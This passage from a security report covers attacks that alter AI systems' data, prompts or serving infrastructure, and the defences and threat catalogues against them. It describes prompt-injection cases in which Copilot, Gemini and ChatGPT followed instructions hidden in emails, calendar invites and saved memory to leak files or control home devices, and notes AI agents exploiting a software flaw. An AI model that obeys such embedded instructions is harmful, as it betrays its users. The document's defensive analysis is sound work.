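Feast, an open-source feature store, provides the clearest public evidence that attackers could make such changes. In August 2026, Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18941* (2026) disclosed that Feast required no login by default. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known software flaw.) Companies often run many programs on a shared group of computers called a cluster. Unless someone had restricted network access, any program in Feast's cluster could read or change the features of every team using that installation.

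Red Hat released fixes for three versions of its OpenShift AI product. Its official record of the flaw lists a severity of 7.7 out of 10, based on a high risk to confidentiality and none to integrity (the correctness of data). The integrity rating is hard to reconcile with the flaw's description, since outsiders could write features as well as read them, according to the original bug report. A security team that relied on the score alone would expect data theft and could overlook false fraud decisions.

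Red Hat's *CVE-2026-18947* (2026) covers a related flaw, in which some requests to reload the online database skipped the permission check. An attacker could use it to overwrite every team's current features. The reload recalculates values from historical data, so the attacker could not choose a particular customer's value this way, but could disrupt many decisions at once.

Other flaws could give an attacker control of the software around the store. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-23537* describes a critical flaw that let anyone with network access write files to Feast's server without logging in. GitLab's *CVE-2025-11157* (2026) describes another in the job that loads feature values. An attacker who could change the job's configuration files could use it to run their own commands.

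There is very little evidence that anyone has used these weaknesses to falsify a model's input. On August 11, 2026, the day after the missing login became public, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no known exploitation of it. None of the Feast reports describes a real case in which someone altered features. This is only weak reassurance, because a bank that let a fraudulent payment through would probably blame the model before suspecting that someone had changed one number.

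### Documents that language models consult

Many chatbots and AI agents also depend on stored data. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the language model's input. The collection may include a company's files, a user's email or notes that the agent saved earlier. Someone who can add a document to the collection can influence later answers without changing the model.

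Researchers have attacked several collections to which outsiders can add documents without breaking in. MITRE describes EchoLeak, a 2025 attack that researchers at Aim Security demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot. They sent an email containing hidden instructions. When Copilot later retrieved the email as background for an answer, it followed the instructions to search the user's files and send confidential information to the attacker. The user did not have to open the email. Microsoft fixed the flaw and found no evidence that criminals had used it.

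Researchers at SafeBreach used calendar invitations to attack Google's Gemini in a similar way. When the user asked about upcoming events, instructions hidden in an event title could make Gemini delete appointments or control the windows, lights and boiler in a connected home. Like the vehicle attacks, this one could affect physical devices, but the attacker never approached a sensor.

ZombieAgent, which Radware researchers demonstrated on ChatGPT, also changed the assistant's saved memory. The false memories contained instructions to keep collecting sensitive information and to consult an email from the attacker in later conversations, so the attack continued after the first conversation ended.

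In all three demonstrations, the model followed instructions in text that it should have treated only as information. A perfect model would have ignored those instructions, so part of the fault lay in the model. But training a model to resist hidden instructions would not stop it from repeating false facts. If an attacker replaces a supplier's bank account number in a company file, even a perfect model will repeat the wrong number if it consults only that file.

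### Testing the defences

A *digital signature* lets a recipient check that data have not changed since the holder of a secret key signed them. If a CT scanner signed every image, the radiologist's software could detect an alteration made on the network, as long as it checked the signature and the attacker could not get the secret key. Encryption with properly checked certificates would also have blocked the device in the hospital test, but it would not protect images already in the archive.

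*Access control* limits who can write data, while *lineage* records show where each value came from and what has changed it. A third approach recalculates the value from the original records and compares the result with the stored value. The table applies all three to the fraud example, in which the correct value of f is 1. It assumes the attacker cannot edit the lineage records.

| How f becomes 0 | Signature on the value | Access control on the store | Lineage record | Comparison with payment records |
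|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outsider overwrites it | Detects the change | Blocks it | Has no matching entry | Detects the change |
| An outsider restores an old, signed 0 | Passes unless the software checks its age | Blocks it | Has no matching entry | Detects the change |
| An attacker controls the job that calculates f | Passes | Passes | Has a normal entry | Detects the change |
| An attacker falsifies the payment records | Passes | Passes | Has a normal entry | Passes |

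Comparison is the only one of the four that catches an attacker inside the calculating job. It works because the attacker would have to change both values to match, which is also why protecting one of the two meters on a power line works. The second calculation must therefore run separately and use records that the first job cannot edit. The hospital's two transmissions lacked this protection because both passed through the hidden device, which could have altered them in the same way.

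Rajula built the parts needed for such a check, but to measure outdated values, not attacks. The test system kept a separate log of events. For each decision, a program calculated the correct features from the log and compared the outcome they gave with the outcome from the stored features. A security check would have to allow for normal delays, or it would flag every customer whose latest payment had not yet reached the store. It could do this by recalculating the value as of its last update instead of the present.

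Recalculating every feature for every payment would defeat the purpose of the store. A bank could check a random share of payments, s, but the chance of catching a false value after n uses is only:

chance = 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If the bank checks 1% of payments, it has a 63% chance of catching an altered value that the model uses 100 times, but only a 1% chance of catching one that the attacker needs only once. Checking every large payment would be a better use of the same effort.

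The bank must also decide what to do when a value fails. In Rajula's simulation, one policy replaced any value that was too old with the last acceptable one. When the age limit was too strict for the system ever to meet, 92% of the resulting decisions were wrong. Waiting for fresh values kept errors to 2.4% or less but delayed the request by up to several seconds. For a suspicious payment, a short wait is probably safer.

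Access control would have prevented the simplest attacks on Feast, but Red Hat warns in its advice on CVE-2026-18947 that any logged-in user could still trigger the overwrite. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-56121*, the software ran the dangerous step before checking permissions, although Red Hat's default configurations did not expose the vulnerable part. Restricting which machines can reach the store gives some protection against both vulnerabilities.

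Lineage records are most useful after someone suspects an attack, when they can show which decisions relied on a false value and which earlier version to restore. For the memory of AI agents, MITRE recommends recording the source of every update, keeping known good versions and isolating suspicious entries. In the email and calendar attacks, such a record would correctly name an outside sender, but that helps only if the software treats the text as untrusted, for example by asking the user before the agent acts on it.

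All these defences are weakest when the attacker controls the source. The fraudsters in China controlled the phones, and a malicious vehicle signs its own false scans. A signature made inside the camera's hardware could expose a virtual camera, but not a convincing video played on a screen in front of the lens. For shared driving data, the best check is an honest vehicle with a view of the same place. Without one, the receiving car can slow down in response to the report, but can't treat it as proof that the road is clear.

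## 2023 to 2026: break-ins to the servers that run models

An attacker who takes over the server that runs a model has less need to tamper with stored features or documents, because every request and answer passes through that server. Intruders have broken into such servers since at least 2023. There is good evidence that what many of them did there differs from what researchers fear most.

### What serving software does

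When someone sends a question to a chatbot, the serving software checks who sent it and picks a machine with the model loaded. It adds the *system prompt*, standing instructions from the operator that users don't normally see. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. The serving software chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats this process until the answer is complete. Other software may filter the answer before the user receives it.

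The model file supplies only the probabilities, so an intruder can change the answer at any other step. Suppose a user asks whether a contract allows early termination, and the model gives "no" a probability of 0.9 and "yes" 0.1. Many serving programs let the operator add a number, b, to a token's score before the choice, which has this effect:

new odds = old odds × eᵇ

The odds of "yes" start at 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If an intruder sets b to 4, the odds rise to about 6.1, a probability of 86%, and the user will usually get the wrong answer even though the model itself favored the right one.

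The same applies to models that produce a number. The fraud detector in the earlier example gave a suspicious payment a score of 0.73, and the bank blocked it because the score was above 0.5. The table shows what an intruder on the server could do about that payment. The outdated model in the fourth row is invented and calculates sigmoid(−3 + 2f).

| What the intruder changes | Score the model calculates | Score the bank receives | Result |
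|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.73 | 0.73 | Blocked |
| The request, so that f is 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 | Passes |
| The output | 0.73 | 0.10 | Passes |
| The route, so that an outdated model answers | 0.27 | 0.27 | Passes |
| The service, by stopping it | None | None | Depends on the bank's rule for missing scores |

The detector's own file stays the same in every row, so a bank that checked only that file would find nothing wrong.

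### Ray's open job interface

The best-documented break-ins involve Ray, open-source software that runs a Python program across a cluster of machines. Companies use it to train, tune and serve models. Developers send programs to the cluster through a job interface, and until late 2025 Ray had no built-in way to check who was sending them.

Researchers at the security company Bishop Fox found this in August 2023. Anyone who could reach the interface over a network could submit and delete jobs, according to Wiz's *CVE-2023-48022*. Since a job can contain any program, this access effectively gave them control of the cluster.

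In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, wrote that the missing login was "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug". It argued that Ray is meant to run whatever code its users send, so a person who can reach the interface gains nothing they were not already meant to have. In its view, the network around the cluster should keep strangers out. Anyscale also worried that users would trust a login too much and neglect network security. It had fixed four other reported flaws, and it promised to add authentication in a later version as an extra layer.

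The argument is consistent, and Google Cloud likewise advised customers to add protections around Ray. But this approach depended on users isolating their clusters, and many did not. Oligo Security, which discovered the break-ins, pointed out that Ray's official guide for Kubernetes, a common system for managing clusters, encouraged people to open Ray's control page to every network connection. AI specialists with little security training often set up these clusters.

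The disagreement also made the problem harder to notice. The US National Vulnerability Database's entry, *CVE-2023-48022 Detail*, is labelled "Disputed". Many scanning tools skip disputed entries, and Google's open-source vulnerability database did not list this one when Oligo checked.

### The two campaigns

The earliest break-in Oligo found dates from September 5, 2023, more than two months before Anyscale's reply. The campaign was still running when Oligo published its findings in March 2024. By then Oligo had identified hundreds of compromised clusters, each with many machines, at organisations including medical companies, video analytics firms and universities. Oligo believed a single established group was behind much of the activity, because the same patterns recurred across clusters.

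Anyscale responded with a free tool that tests whether outsiders can reach a cluster. Even so, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025), in *ShadowRay 2.0*, counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet in November 2025, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Only some of those servers were vulnerable or already compromised, and some were decoys that researchers had set up to attract attackers.

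A different group ran the second campaign, which may have begun in September 2024. It broke in the same way as the first but spread by itself. The attackers used Ray's scheduling feature to run their program on every machine in the cluster, then used those machines to search the internet for more open clusters. Infected machines checked GitLab, a site where programmers store code, for new instructions every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the attackers' account on November 5, and by November 10 they had moved to a rival site, GitHub. When GitHub blocked them a week later, they opened a new account within two hours. Leftover comments in the malicious code suggest that they wrote much of it with a language model.

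### A flaw behind the firewall

Ray running on a developer's laptop can be exposed to websites even if nothing outside the laptop can connect to it, because the developer's web browser can, and the browser runs code from every site the developer visits.

Browsers normally stop a page on one site from reading another site's data, and they tell sites apart by name. In *DNS rebinding*, the attacker's site name points first to the attacker's server and then to the developer's own machine. The browser treats the two as one site and lets the page send commands to Ray. Ray was meant to block requests from browsers by checking the label that browsers use to identify themselves, but Firefox and Safari let a page change that label. A malicious advertisement could be enough to carry out the attack, according to OSV's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025). The flaw, CVE-2025-62593,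 has a severity of 9.4 out of 10, and Anyscale fixed it in Ray 2.52.0.

MITRE's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025), the official record of the flaw, includes an assessment from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). In November 2025 the agency knew of a demonstration but no attacks. On August 17, 2026, CISA added the flaw to its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog*, a list of flaws that attackers have used in practice. stack.watch's *Ray RCE via Browser Before 2.52.0 (User-Agent Bypass)* (2025) reproduces the agency's entry, which describes a code injection flaw that developers could trigger through Firefox and Safari. A forecast on the same page put the chance of exploitation within 30 days at 0.37%, although attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

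SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* (2026) reported that US federal agencies had three days to install the fix. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* gives the deadline as August 20, while stack.watch gives it as August 21. CISA did not say who the attackers were or what they did after breaking in.

Besides the flaw in Ray, CISA's list includes one in MLflow, which companies use to track and store versions of their models. It was among the nine flaws CISA added that week, according to *8/17至8/23 Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog(KEV)週報* (2026), a bulletin from Taiwan's computer emergency team, TWCERT/CC. In September CISA added a flaw in LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to different language models, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). An attacker who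 controls a gateway could alter requests or send them to another model, but the listing shows only that attackers exploited the flaw. In November AI agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a program for labelling medical images, and gained full control of the machine, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026).

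### TorchServe, Triton and copied code

Ray manages whole clusters. Other programs do only the serving, and researchers have found ways to take over several of them.

TorchServe serves models built with PyTorch, a popular machine learning library. In October 2023, researchers at Oligo reported that its management interface was open to other machines by default and required no login. An intruder could make the server fetch a model from any web address (CVE-2023-43654). A second flaw, in a library that TorchServe used to read configuration files, let a malicious file run commands. Together, the flaws let an intruder take control of the server and read, replace or delete its models. Even without the second flaw, an intruder might have been able to load a new model in place of the real one.

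The attack on NVIDIA's Triton server, which researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed in August 2025, took more steps. Triton's processes exchange data through a private area of memory, and a specially crafted oversized request produced an error message that contained the area's name. Triton also let users share memory with the server to speed up large requests, but it did not check whether the area a user named was Triton's private one. An intruder could therefore read and write Triton's internal messages, and from there take control of the server without logging in. NVIDIA's bulletin listed data tampering among the possible results. NVIDIA fixed the flaws before the disclosure, and there were no reports of attacks at that time.

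In November 2025 Oligo reported that several competing products shared the same security flaw. Large models run on many machines or processes at once, and these must send each other messages. The affected programs packed their messages with pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. A program that unpacks a pickled message also carries out those instructions, so anyone who can send it a message can run code on it. Oligo had first found the flaw in Meta's Llama Stack, and Meta replaced pickle with a format that holds only data. But vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max server contained similar code, partly because developers had copied it from one project to another.

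These message channels should be reachable only from inside the cluster, which makes them harder to attack than an open management page. They matter more once an intruder is inside. In the affected configuration of vLLM, for example, someone who controlled the main machine could take control of all the others. Ray carries a similar risk by design. Its *Security* documentation warns that Ray relies heavily on a variant of pickle and that users should run only code they trust.

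### What the intruders did

The best evidence concerns cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by performing calculations. AI clusters attract miners because they contain expensive graphics processors. Oligo traced one miner from the first campaign to an account that ranked 148th of 3,216 in its mining pool. It also estimated that the computing power open to the attackers was worth almost a billion dollars, based partly on rental prices of up to $858,480 a year for one machine. This estimate does not measure the attackers' income, and Oligo wrote only that the machines "might have been compromised".

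The second group took more care to avoid attention. Its program used about 60% of a cluster's processors and hid its use of the graphics processors, so Ray's control page showed them as idle. One victim had more than a thousand active machines.

Theft is also well documented, but the reports mix what intruders took with what they could have taken. Job histories from the first campaign show that intruders read files of scrambled passwords. Lumelsky and Elbaz report that intruders in the second campaign copied database usernames and passwords. Researchers also found keys to payment accounts and to stores of models, and a 240-gigabyte archive of one company's code, models and data, all within the intruders' reach. The reports do not establish that anyone used the keys or copied the archive.

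The second group used its victims' machines to flood other websites with connections, probably including those of rival mining operations. It also shut down programs that competed with its miner for processors. Most of these were other criminals' miners, but some were the victims' own programs, so a company running its model on that cluster could have an outage.

Neither report describes an attacker altering a model's answer. Oligo's 2024 report comes closest, with a picture of a compromised cluster handling a user's question in real time and a warning that the attacker could change customers' requests or the responses. The TorchServe, Triton and messaging flaws would also have let an attacker do this, since whoever controls the server controls its output. The evidence for those flaws, however, is researchers' demonstrations of control, not records of attacks on victims.

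Attackers may prefer mining partly because it pays immediately and works the same way on every cluster, while profiting from changing a model's answers requires knowing the particular business. A fraudster who wanted one bank to accept a payment would have a reason to change its model's answers, unlike a group that scans the whole internet for open clusters.

The other possible reason is that nobody was looking. The researchers found these campaigns through job histories, heavy processor use and connections to mining pools. An intruder who changed a few of a model's answers would leave none of those signs. Lumelsky and Elbaz's report is therefore good evidence that this group wanted processors, but it provides little evidence about quieter intruders. Oligo sells software that detects such break-ins, so it has a commercial interest in the threat, but it published enough technical detail for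 others to check much of its account.

### The change to Grok's instructions

In the clearest public case of someone changing a model's behaviour by altering how it was served, no outside break-in has been reported. On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Its developer, xAI, announced the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed the company's review process.

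xAI did not name the person, and its statement is the only account of the change from inside the company. It fits what users saw, however. The behaviour appeared suddenly, concerned a single topic and stopped soon afterwards, which is what one would expect from an added instruction. Retraining would be a slower and less likely explanation.

A better model might have left out South African politics as irrelevant to baseball. But it could not have detected that the instruction was unauthorised, because the prompt arrived through the operator's usual channel. Even a perfect model might have followed an instruction to recommend one company's products whenever users asked for advice, since operators give legitimate instructions of that kind every day.

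This change was also easy to notice because thousands of people could read Grok's public replies, and the replies were plainly off topic. An instruction that affected only answers to questions about its subject, in private conversations, might have lasted much longer.

In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic replies. xAI blamed an update to code that ran before the model. It said the update was independent of the model itself and had been active for 16 hours. Although this was the company's own mistake, it is further evidence that changing a chatbot's context can drastically alter its behaviour without changing its weights.

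xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and have staff monitor the bot at all hours. Publication helps only if outsiders can tell that the published prompt is the one in use.

### Keeping intruders out

Authentication would have blocked the way attackers got in during both Ray campaigns. Since version 2.52.0, Ray has been able to require a token, a shared secret that every request must carry. Saglam (2025), in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray*, described this as an "opt-out" feature, but according to Ray's instructions for that version, users must switch it on themselves. Version 2.59 turns it on by default for many single-machine clusters, and 2.61 extends the default to all clusters. Tokens should also stop the browser attack, because a malicious page would not have the secret.

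Every user of a Ray cluster shares one login token, which never expires and which Ray stores unencrypted. Unless traffic is encrypted separately, the token also crosses the network in readable form. An intruder who steals it has the same access as a legitimate user, and the attackers in both campaigns collected credentials. A login requirement also would not have prevented the change to Grok's prompt if the person responsible already had an account.

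Isolation limits who can reach the server and what an intruder can reach from it. Ray's documentation still treats isolation as the main protection and tokens as an addition. Ray does not separate jobs within a cluster, so if a company runs an experiment and a customer service model on the same cluster, anyone who compromises the experiment can reach the model. Running them on separate clusters prevents this. Limiting outgoing connections would also help, because miners have to contact their pool and remote intruders need a connection for their commands. But an intruder who only wants to change the model's answers can do so through the server's normal replies, without any unusual connection.

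### Detecting altered answers

*Attestation* is a way for a server to prove which software it has loaded. As the machine starts, a protected chip records each program in turn:

new value = hash(old value, fingerprint of the next program)

A hash turns any data into a short string, and it is practically impossible to find different data that give the same string. If an intruder replaces one program, every later value changes, and the intruder cannot restore the original final value by loading something else afterwards. To check the server, a user sends it a random number. The chip signs that number together with the final value, and the user compares the value with the one for approved software. The random number prevents the server from replaying an old report from when it ran approved software.

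In Apple's Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024, an iPhone sends a request only to servers that can prove they run software from a public log, which outside researchers can inspect. This makes it much harder to use a secretly modified serving program.

Attestation would probably not have exposed the Ray intruders, though. They had Ray run a job, which is its normal function, so they did not need to replace it and its fingerprint would have stayed correct. To catch them, the check would have had to cover every program the cluster ran. Attestation can also miss memory attacks such as the one on Triton, because they change a program after the chip has recorded it. A system prompt is data, so the chip records it only if the designers include it. Had xAI done so, users could have seen that Grok's prompt no longer matched the approved one, provided that the person who changed the prompt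 could not also change the list of approved values.

An operator can instead check the model's answers, either by sending test questions with known answers or by rerunning a saved sample of real requests on a separate machine that holds the approved model and prompt. The table compares these methods.

| What the intruder does | Attestation of the serving software | Test questions | Rerunning saved requests |
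|---|---|---|---|
| Installs a serving program that alters every answer | Detects it | Detect it | Detects it |
| Uses a Ray job to alter one customer's answers | Misses it | Miss it unless they resemble that customer's requests | Detects it if the sample includes that customer |
| Adds an instruction to the system prompt | Detects it only if it covers the prompt | Detect it if they trigger the instruction | Detects it if the instruction affects a sampled answer |
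| Changes requests before the operator saves them | Depends on how the intruder does it | May detect it | Misses it |

Rerunning requests is the most useful of the three against an intruder who targets particular people but, as the last row shows, the operator has to save the original request before it reaches the suspect server. Otherwise, the separate machine will repeat the calculation on false input.

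The comparison is simple for the fraud detector, because 0.73 and 0.10 cannot both be right. A language model may give different answers to the same question, since the serving software usually chooses tokens partly at random. In the contract example, the genuine model answers "yes" one time in ten, so a single "yes" is weak evidence of tampering. In 20 attempts, the genuine model should answer "yes" about twice and the altered server about 17 times. The genuine model would almost never reach 17 by chance.

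Gao, Liang and Guestrin turned this into a general test in *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which compares samples of text from a service with samples from a trusted copy of the model. They tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave answers that differed measurably from those of Meta's released weights. The most likely causes were the providers' own changes, such as compressing the model to save money. An operator can use the test to detect that a model's answers have been altered, but not to determine whether an engineer or an intruder was responsible.

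## 2020 to 2026: what the threat catalogues list and leave out

Several of the main threat catalogues name some of the attacks described so far, and others have entries broad enough to include them. The more common gap is a missing link between an attack and its effect on the learned component. Catalogues of AI threats concentrate on the model, while general security catalogues concentrate on computers and networks, so both kinds might fail to prompt an engineer to ask what a detector would do with a false lidar scan.

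In this comparison, a catalogue *names* an attack if it explicitly mentions the attack or its target. It covers an attack *generically* if a broader entry would include the attack. Otherwise the attack is *absent*. A generic entry is less useful on a checklist because it mainly helps analysts who already have the particular attack in mind.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, began the ATLAS catalogue in 2020. It sorts attacks by *tactic*, the attacker's aim at a given stage, such as getting into a system. A *technique* is a way of achieving that aim, and some techniques have more specific sub-techniques. ATLAS had 30 techniques in October 2021, according to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), and 66 in September 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). The July 2026 version has 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques and 37 mitigations.

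A search of the tactics, techniques and mitigations in that version gives these results:

| Term | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Lidar, radar, camera | One mitigation, which recommends combining several sensors |
| Sensor | The same mitigation, one tactic, and two entries on equipment that attackers obtain |
| GPS or GNSS | Nowhere |
| Feature store | Nowhere |
| Serving or inference software | Mainly entries on compromised software and model files |

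The main entry for sensor attacks is the technique Physical Environment Access, which MITRE added in May 2021. It covers attackers who influence a model through the place where the system collects its data. This is broad enough to include false lidar points, a projected pedestrian or a roadside mirror, but the entry lists none of them as examples. The entry describes physical attacks as modified versions of digital ones. That fits an adversarial pattern, which an attacker can design on a computer and then print, but it poorly describes the removal attack that Cao and colleagues demonstrated in 2023, which exploits a lidar's minimum distance and needs no knowledge of the model.

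GPS spoofing hardly fits the entry. FusionRipper misleads a Kalman filter, which follows fixed rules, so there may be no learned model for the false data to influence. A team applying ATLAS strictly would leave this attack out, even if the car depended on learned perception for everything else.

Since March 2025, ATLAS has also included laser pointers and light bulbs that can degrade a sensor. It lists them under Acquire Infrastructure, a technique that covers obtaining equipment. The analyst has to go back to Physical Environment Access for what the attacker then does with the laser.

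Lidar appears only in a defence, Predictive AI Multi-Sensor Fusion, which advises developers to use independent sensors, ideally of different types, and to check them against one another. This is good advice against a phantom object that only one sensor detects. But the frustum attack of 2021 got past several systems that combined a camera with a lidar, and the entry gives no guidance on what a system should do when its sensors disagree.

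Coverage of stored data depends on which kind of model reads it. AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning, from November 2025, covers false information in a database that an AI agent consults. Training Data Poisoning covers data that developers use to train a model. Neither technique covers an attacker who overwrites a value that a bank's fraud detector reads from a feature store while in use, because the detector is not an agent and the value is not training data. A third technique, Craft Adversarial Data, is defined broadly enough to include the overwritten value, since it covers any input modified to get a desired effect from a model. However, most of its sub-techniques are ways of finding and exploiting the model's own errors.

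ATLAS treats a break-in to a server as an ordinary computer intrusion. It tags each technique with the kinds of system the technique applies to. Exploit Public-Facing Application, the technique that best fits the Ray break-ins, is tagged only "Enterprise" and links to the matching entry in ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of computer intrusions.

Some newer entries deal directly with attacks that don't change the model's weights. Modify AI Agent Configuration, from September 2025, includes changes to a system prompt, the method used in the unauthorised change to Grok. Modify Prompt Construction Logic, which MITRE added on July 31, 2026, covers templates and settings that come with a model file and assemble the model's input. MITRE notes that an attacker can use them to manipulate the output "without changing model weights".

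No technique describes an intruder on a running server who lets the model calculate the right answer and then replaces that answer. Unsafe AI Artifacts comes close, but it covers post-processing code bundled with a model, not code that an intruder adds later.

The case studies cover some of what the list of techniques omits. One, on the face-recognition fraud in Shanghai, shows that an attacker can replace a phone's camera feed. The list of techniques includes deepfakes but not the virtual camera that delivers them.

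### NIST AI 100-2

The NIST document by Vassilev and colleagues indexes 23 numbered attack types, none of them specific to sensors, satellite navigation or serving software. In a lidar attack, evasion would include arranging false points to fool a particular detector, but not the laser pulses that put those points in the scan.

The omission follows from the document's subject, adversarial machine learning, which Vassilev and colleagues define as the study of attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning systems. A mirror phantom exploits the way a lidar calculates distance, and would mislead a system of hand-written rules just as well. Vassilev and colleagues also do not intend the taxonomy to be exhaustive.

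The index is more useful for language models. Indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, has its own number and appears under three kinds of harm. An analyst using the index would probably find the attacks on Copilot and Gemini that used emails and calendar invitations.

### ATT&CK and its industrial version

ATT&CK has separate versions for company networks, mobile devices and industrial control systems. The October 2026 release has 227 techniques for company networks and 78 for industrial control systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). The release also added AI-focused techniques for company networks.

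ATT&CK has included one of the attacks in this field since December 2024. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024) describes the first campaign against Ray and matches it to ten techniques and sub-techniques. The intruders exploited a public-facing application, opened remote command lines, copied hashed passwords and used graphics processors for cryptocurrency mining. None of the ten involves changing a model's answers, which is consistent with the public reports.

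The general techniques cover more than this one campaign. In 2020 MITRE added Data Manipulation to the company network version, with sub-techniques for data in storage, in transit and in use by a program. These sub-techniques would cover an edited feature store, a CT scan altered on a hospital network and a fraud score changed on its way to the bank. All three are attacks on data in a computer system, and the definition applies whether a model or a person reads the data.

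MITRE launched the industrial version the same year with a technique called Spoof Reporting Message, in which an attacker sends false readings to operators or controllers. Stuxnet's replayed sensor readings are a similar case. The technique concerns the messages a device sends, so it would not direct an analyst to the light, sound or radio signals that can deceive the device itself.

### Annex 5 of UN Regulation 155

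The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets out the cybersecurity requirements that a manufacturer must meet before an authority approves a new type of road vehicle. Its Annex 5 has legal force, unlike the other catalogues. The manufacturer must consider every threat in Part A of the annex, as well as any other relevant risk. The authority must refuse approval if the manufacturer has not considered all the listed threats.

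The annex lists "interference with short range wireless systems or sensors", which would include jamming a lidar or sending it false pulses, but it does not mention lidar, cameras or machine learning. The matching mitigation is to apply security controls to systems that have remote access. This makes sense for a wireless key but would not stop a laser attack from the roadside.

Another entry covers falsifying the information a sensor collects, with the example of using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The entry comes under physical manipulation of the vehicle, and the only mitigation for that group is to prevent and detect unauthorised access. This does not address someone who puts up a mirror beside the road, because that person never touches the car.

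Annex 5 is more specific about data and software. It lists malicious messages from other vehicles and on the car's internal network, as well as break-ins to the manufacturer's back-end servers. It also covers corrupted updates and parts engineered to enable an attack, which would include the malicious lidar firmware that Hallyburton and Pajic tested. For messages from other vehicles, however, the mitigation is to verify their authenticity and integrity. In collaborative perception, a malicious vehicle with a valid identity can pass that check.

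The annex's most useful advice on sensors is to compare data from different sources to counter attacks on sensors or transmitted data. This is easy to miss because it appears in the part on tampering with a vehicle's monitoring and driving data, such as its mileage, and the annex does not repeat it for interference with sensors.

### The dispute over satellite navigation

Annex 5 lists GNSS messages among those an attacker might spoof. The corresponding mitigation, M10, is that the vehicle "shall verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives". For satellite navigation, that could mean cryptographic authentication, which was not yet in general use in 2022.

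SAE International, an engineering standards body, asked UNECE in July 2022 to clarify the requirement. SAE's *UN R155* (2022) records that CLEPA and OICA, which represent suppliers and carmakers, commented on the proposal. In September the UNECE working party responsible for automated vehicles passed the matter to its cybersecurity group.

The working party discussed it again in January 2023, according to the minutes in SAE's *UN R155* (2023). SAE's expert accepted that authentication might be a good solution, but argued that the annex should not list GNSS as an example until manufacturers had widely deployed the technology. The expert from the International Telecommunication Union confirmed that it was not yet deployed. The US expert added that the annex did not mention alternatives and that other technology could perform equally well.

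The UK's expert thought there had been a misunderstanding, because the regulation did not mandate any technology. SAE's expert agreed that the text did not, but said that an example might become a requirement in practice and that this had already happened to one supplier. The European Commission's expert agreed to review the issue.

The regulation supported both sides. M10 does not mention cryptography, which favours the UK's reading. A manufacturer could therefore argue that comparing the satellite position with other sensors verifies the message well enough. But the regulation also requires manufacturers to implement every listed mitigation relevant to a risk they have identified. They may use another measure if the listed one is irrelevant or insufficient. An explicit exception for technically infeasible mitigations covers cars and lorries only if an authority first approved the type before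 July 1, 2024. SAE had good reason, then, to worry about how a cautious authority or customer would interpret the example.

UNECE then adopted an amendment to improve the explanations and examples for spoofing threats, as UNECE's *UN R155* (2023) records. The wording of the examples changed as follows:

| Version | Examples of messages that an attacker might spoof |
|---|---|
| Before, as SAE's 2022 proposal gives it | "802.11p V2X during platooning, GNSS messages, etc." |
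| After, as the consolidated text of January 2025 gives it | "V2X cooperative awareness or manoeuvre coordination messages, GNSS messages, etc." |

The new wording no longer ties the example of V2X (communication between a vehicle and its surroundings) to one radio standard, 802.11p, and one use, platooning (driving in a close convoy). It still includes GNSS messages, and M10 still applies to them, so SAE did not get the change it wanted on its main point.

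SAE's objection has weakened since Galileo's authentication service became operational in 2025. But authentication does not stop replay attacks, so a manufacturer that installed an authenticating receiver and marked the entry as addressed would still be exposed to them. The rule on insufficient mitigations should prevent this if the manufacturer or the authority recognises the weakness.

The annex may change again. On April 20, 2026, the UK proposed adding entries on operator risks to both the threat and mitigation lists. According to the summary of the UK's *UN R155* (2026), the new entries include spoofed messages, code injection, denial of service, unauthorised access and one attacker posing as many vehicles. These closely match threats the annex already lists for a vehicle's communication channels. The summary does not mention sensors or machine learning, so the proposal seems unlikely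 to fill those gaps.

### Coverage by attack

The table applies the three labels to ATLAS, Annex 5 and the index of NIST AI 100-2. It omits ATT&CK, whose main contribution concerns stored data and servers.

| Attack | ATLAS, July 2026 | NIST AI 100-2 index, 2025 | Annex 5, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNSS spoofing | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Jamming a sensor | Covered generically | Absent | Covered generically |
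| False lidar points | Covered generically | Covered generically if tuned to the model | Covered generically |
| Roadside mirror | Covered generically | Absent | Covered generically, on a broad reading |
| Malware in a lidar's firmware | Covered generically | Absent | Covered generically |
| False data from another vehicle | Covered generically, on a broad reading | Covered generically if tuned to the model | Named |
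| Replaced phone camera feed | Named, in a case study | Absent | Outside its scope |
| Overwritten value in a feature store | Covered generically, on a broad reading | Absent unless the model retrains on it | Outside its scope |
| Instructions hidden in a document | Named | Named | Absent |
| Break-in to a server | Covered generically | Absent | Named, for vehicle back-end servers |
| Changed system prompt | Named | Absent | Absent |

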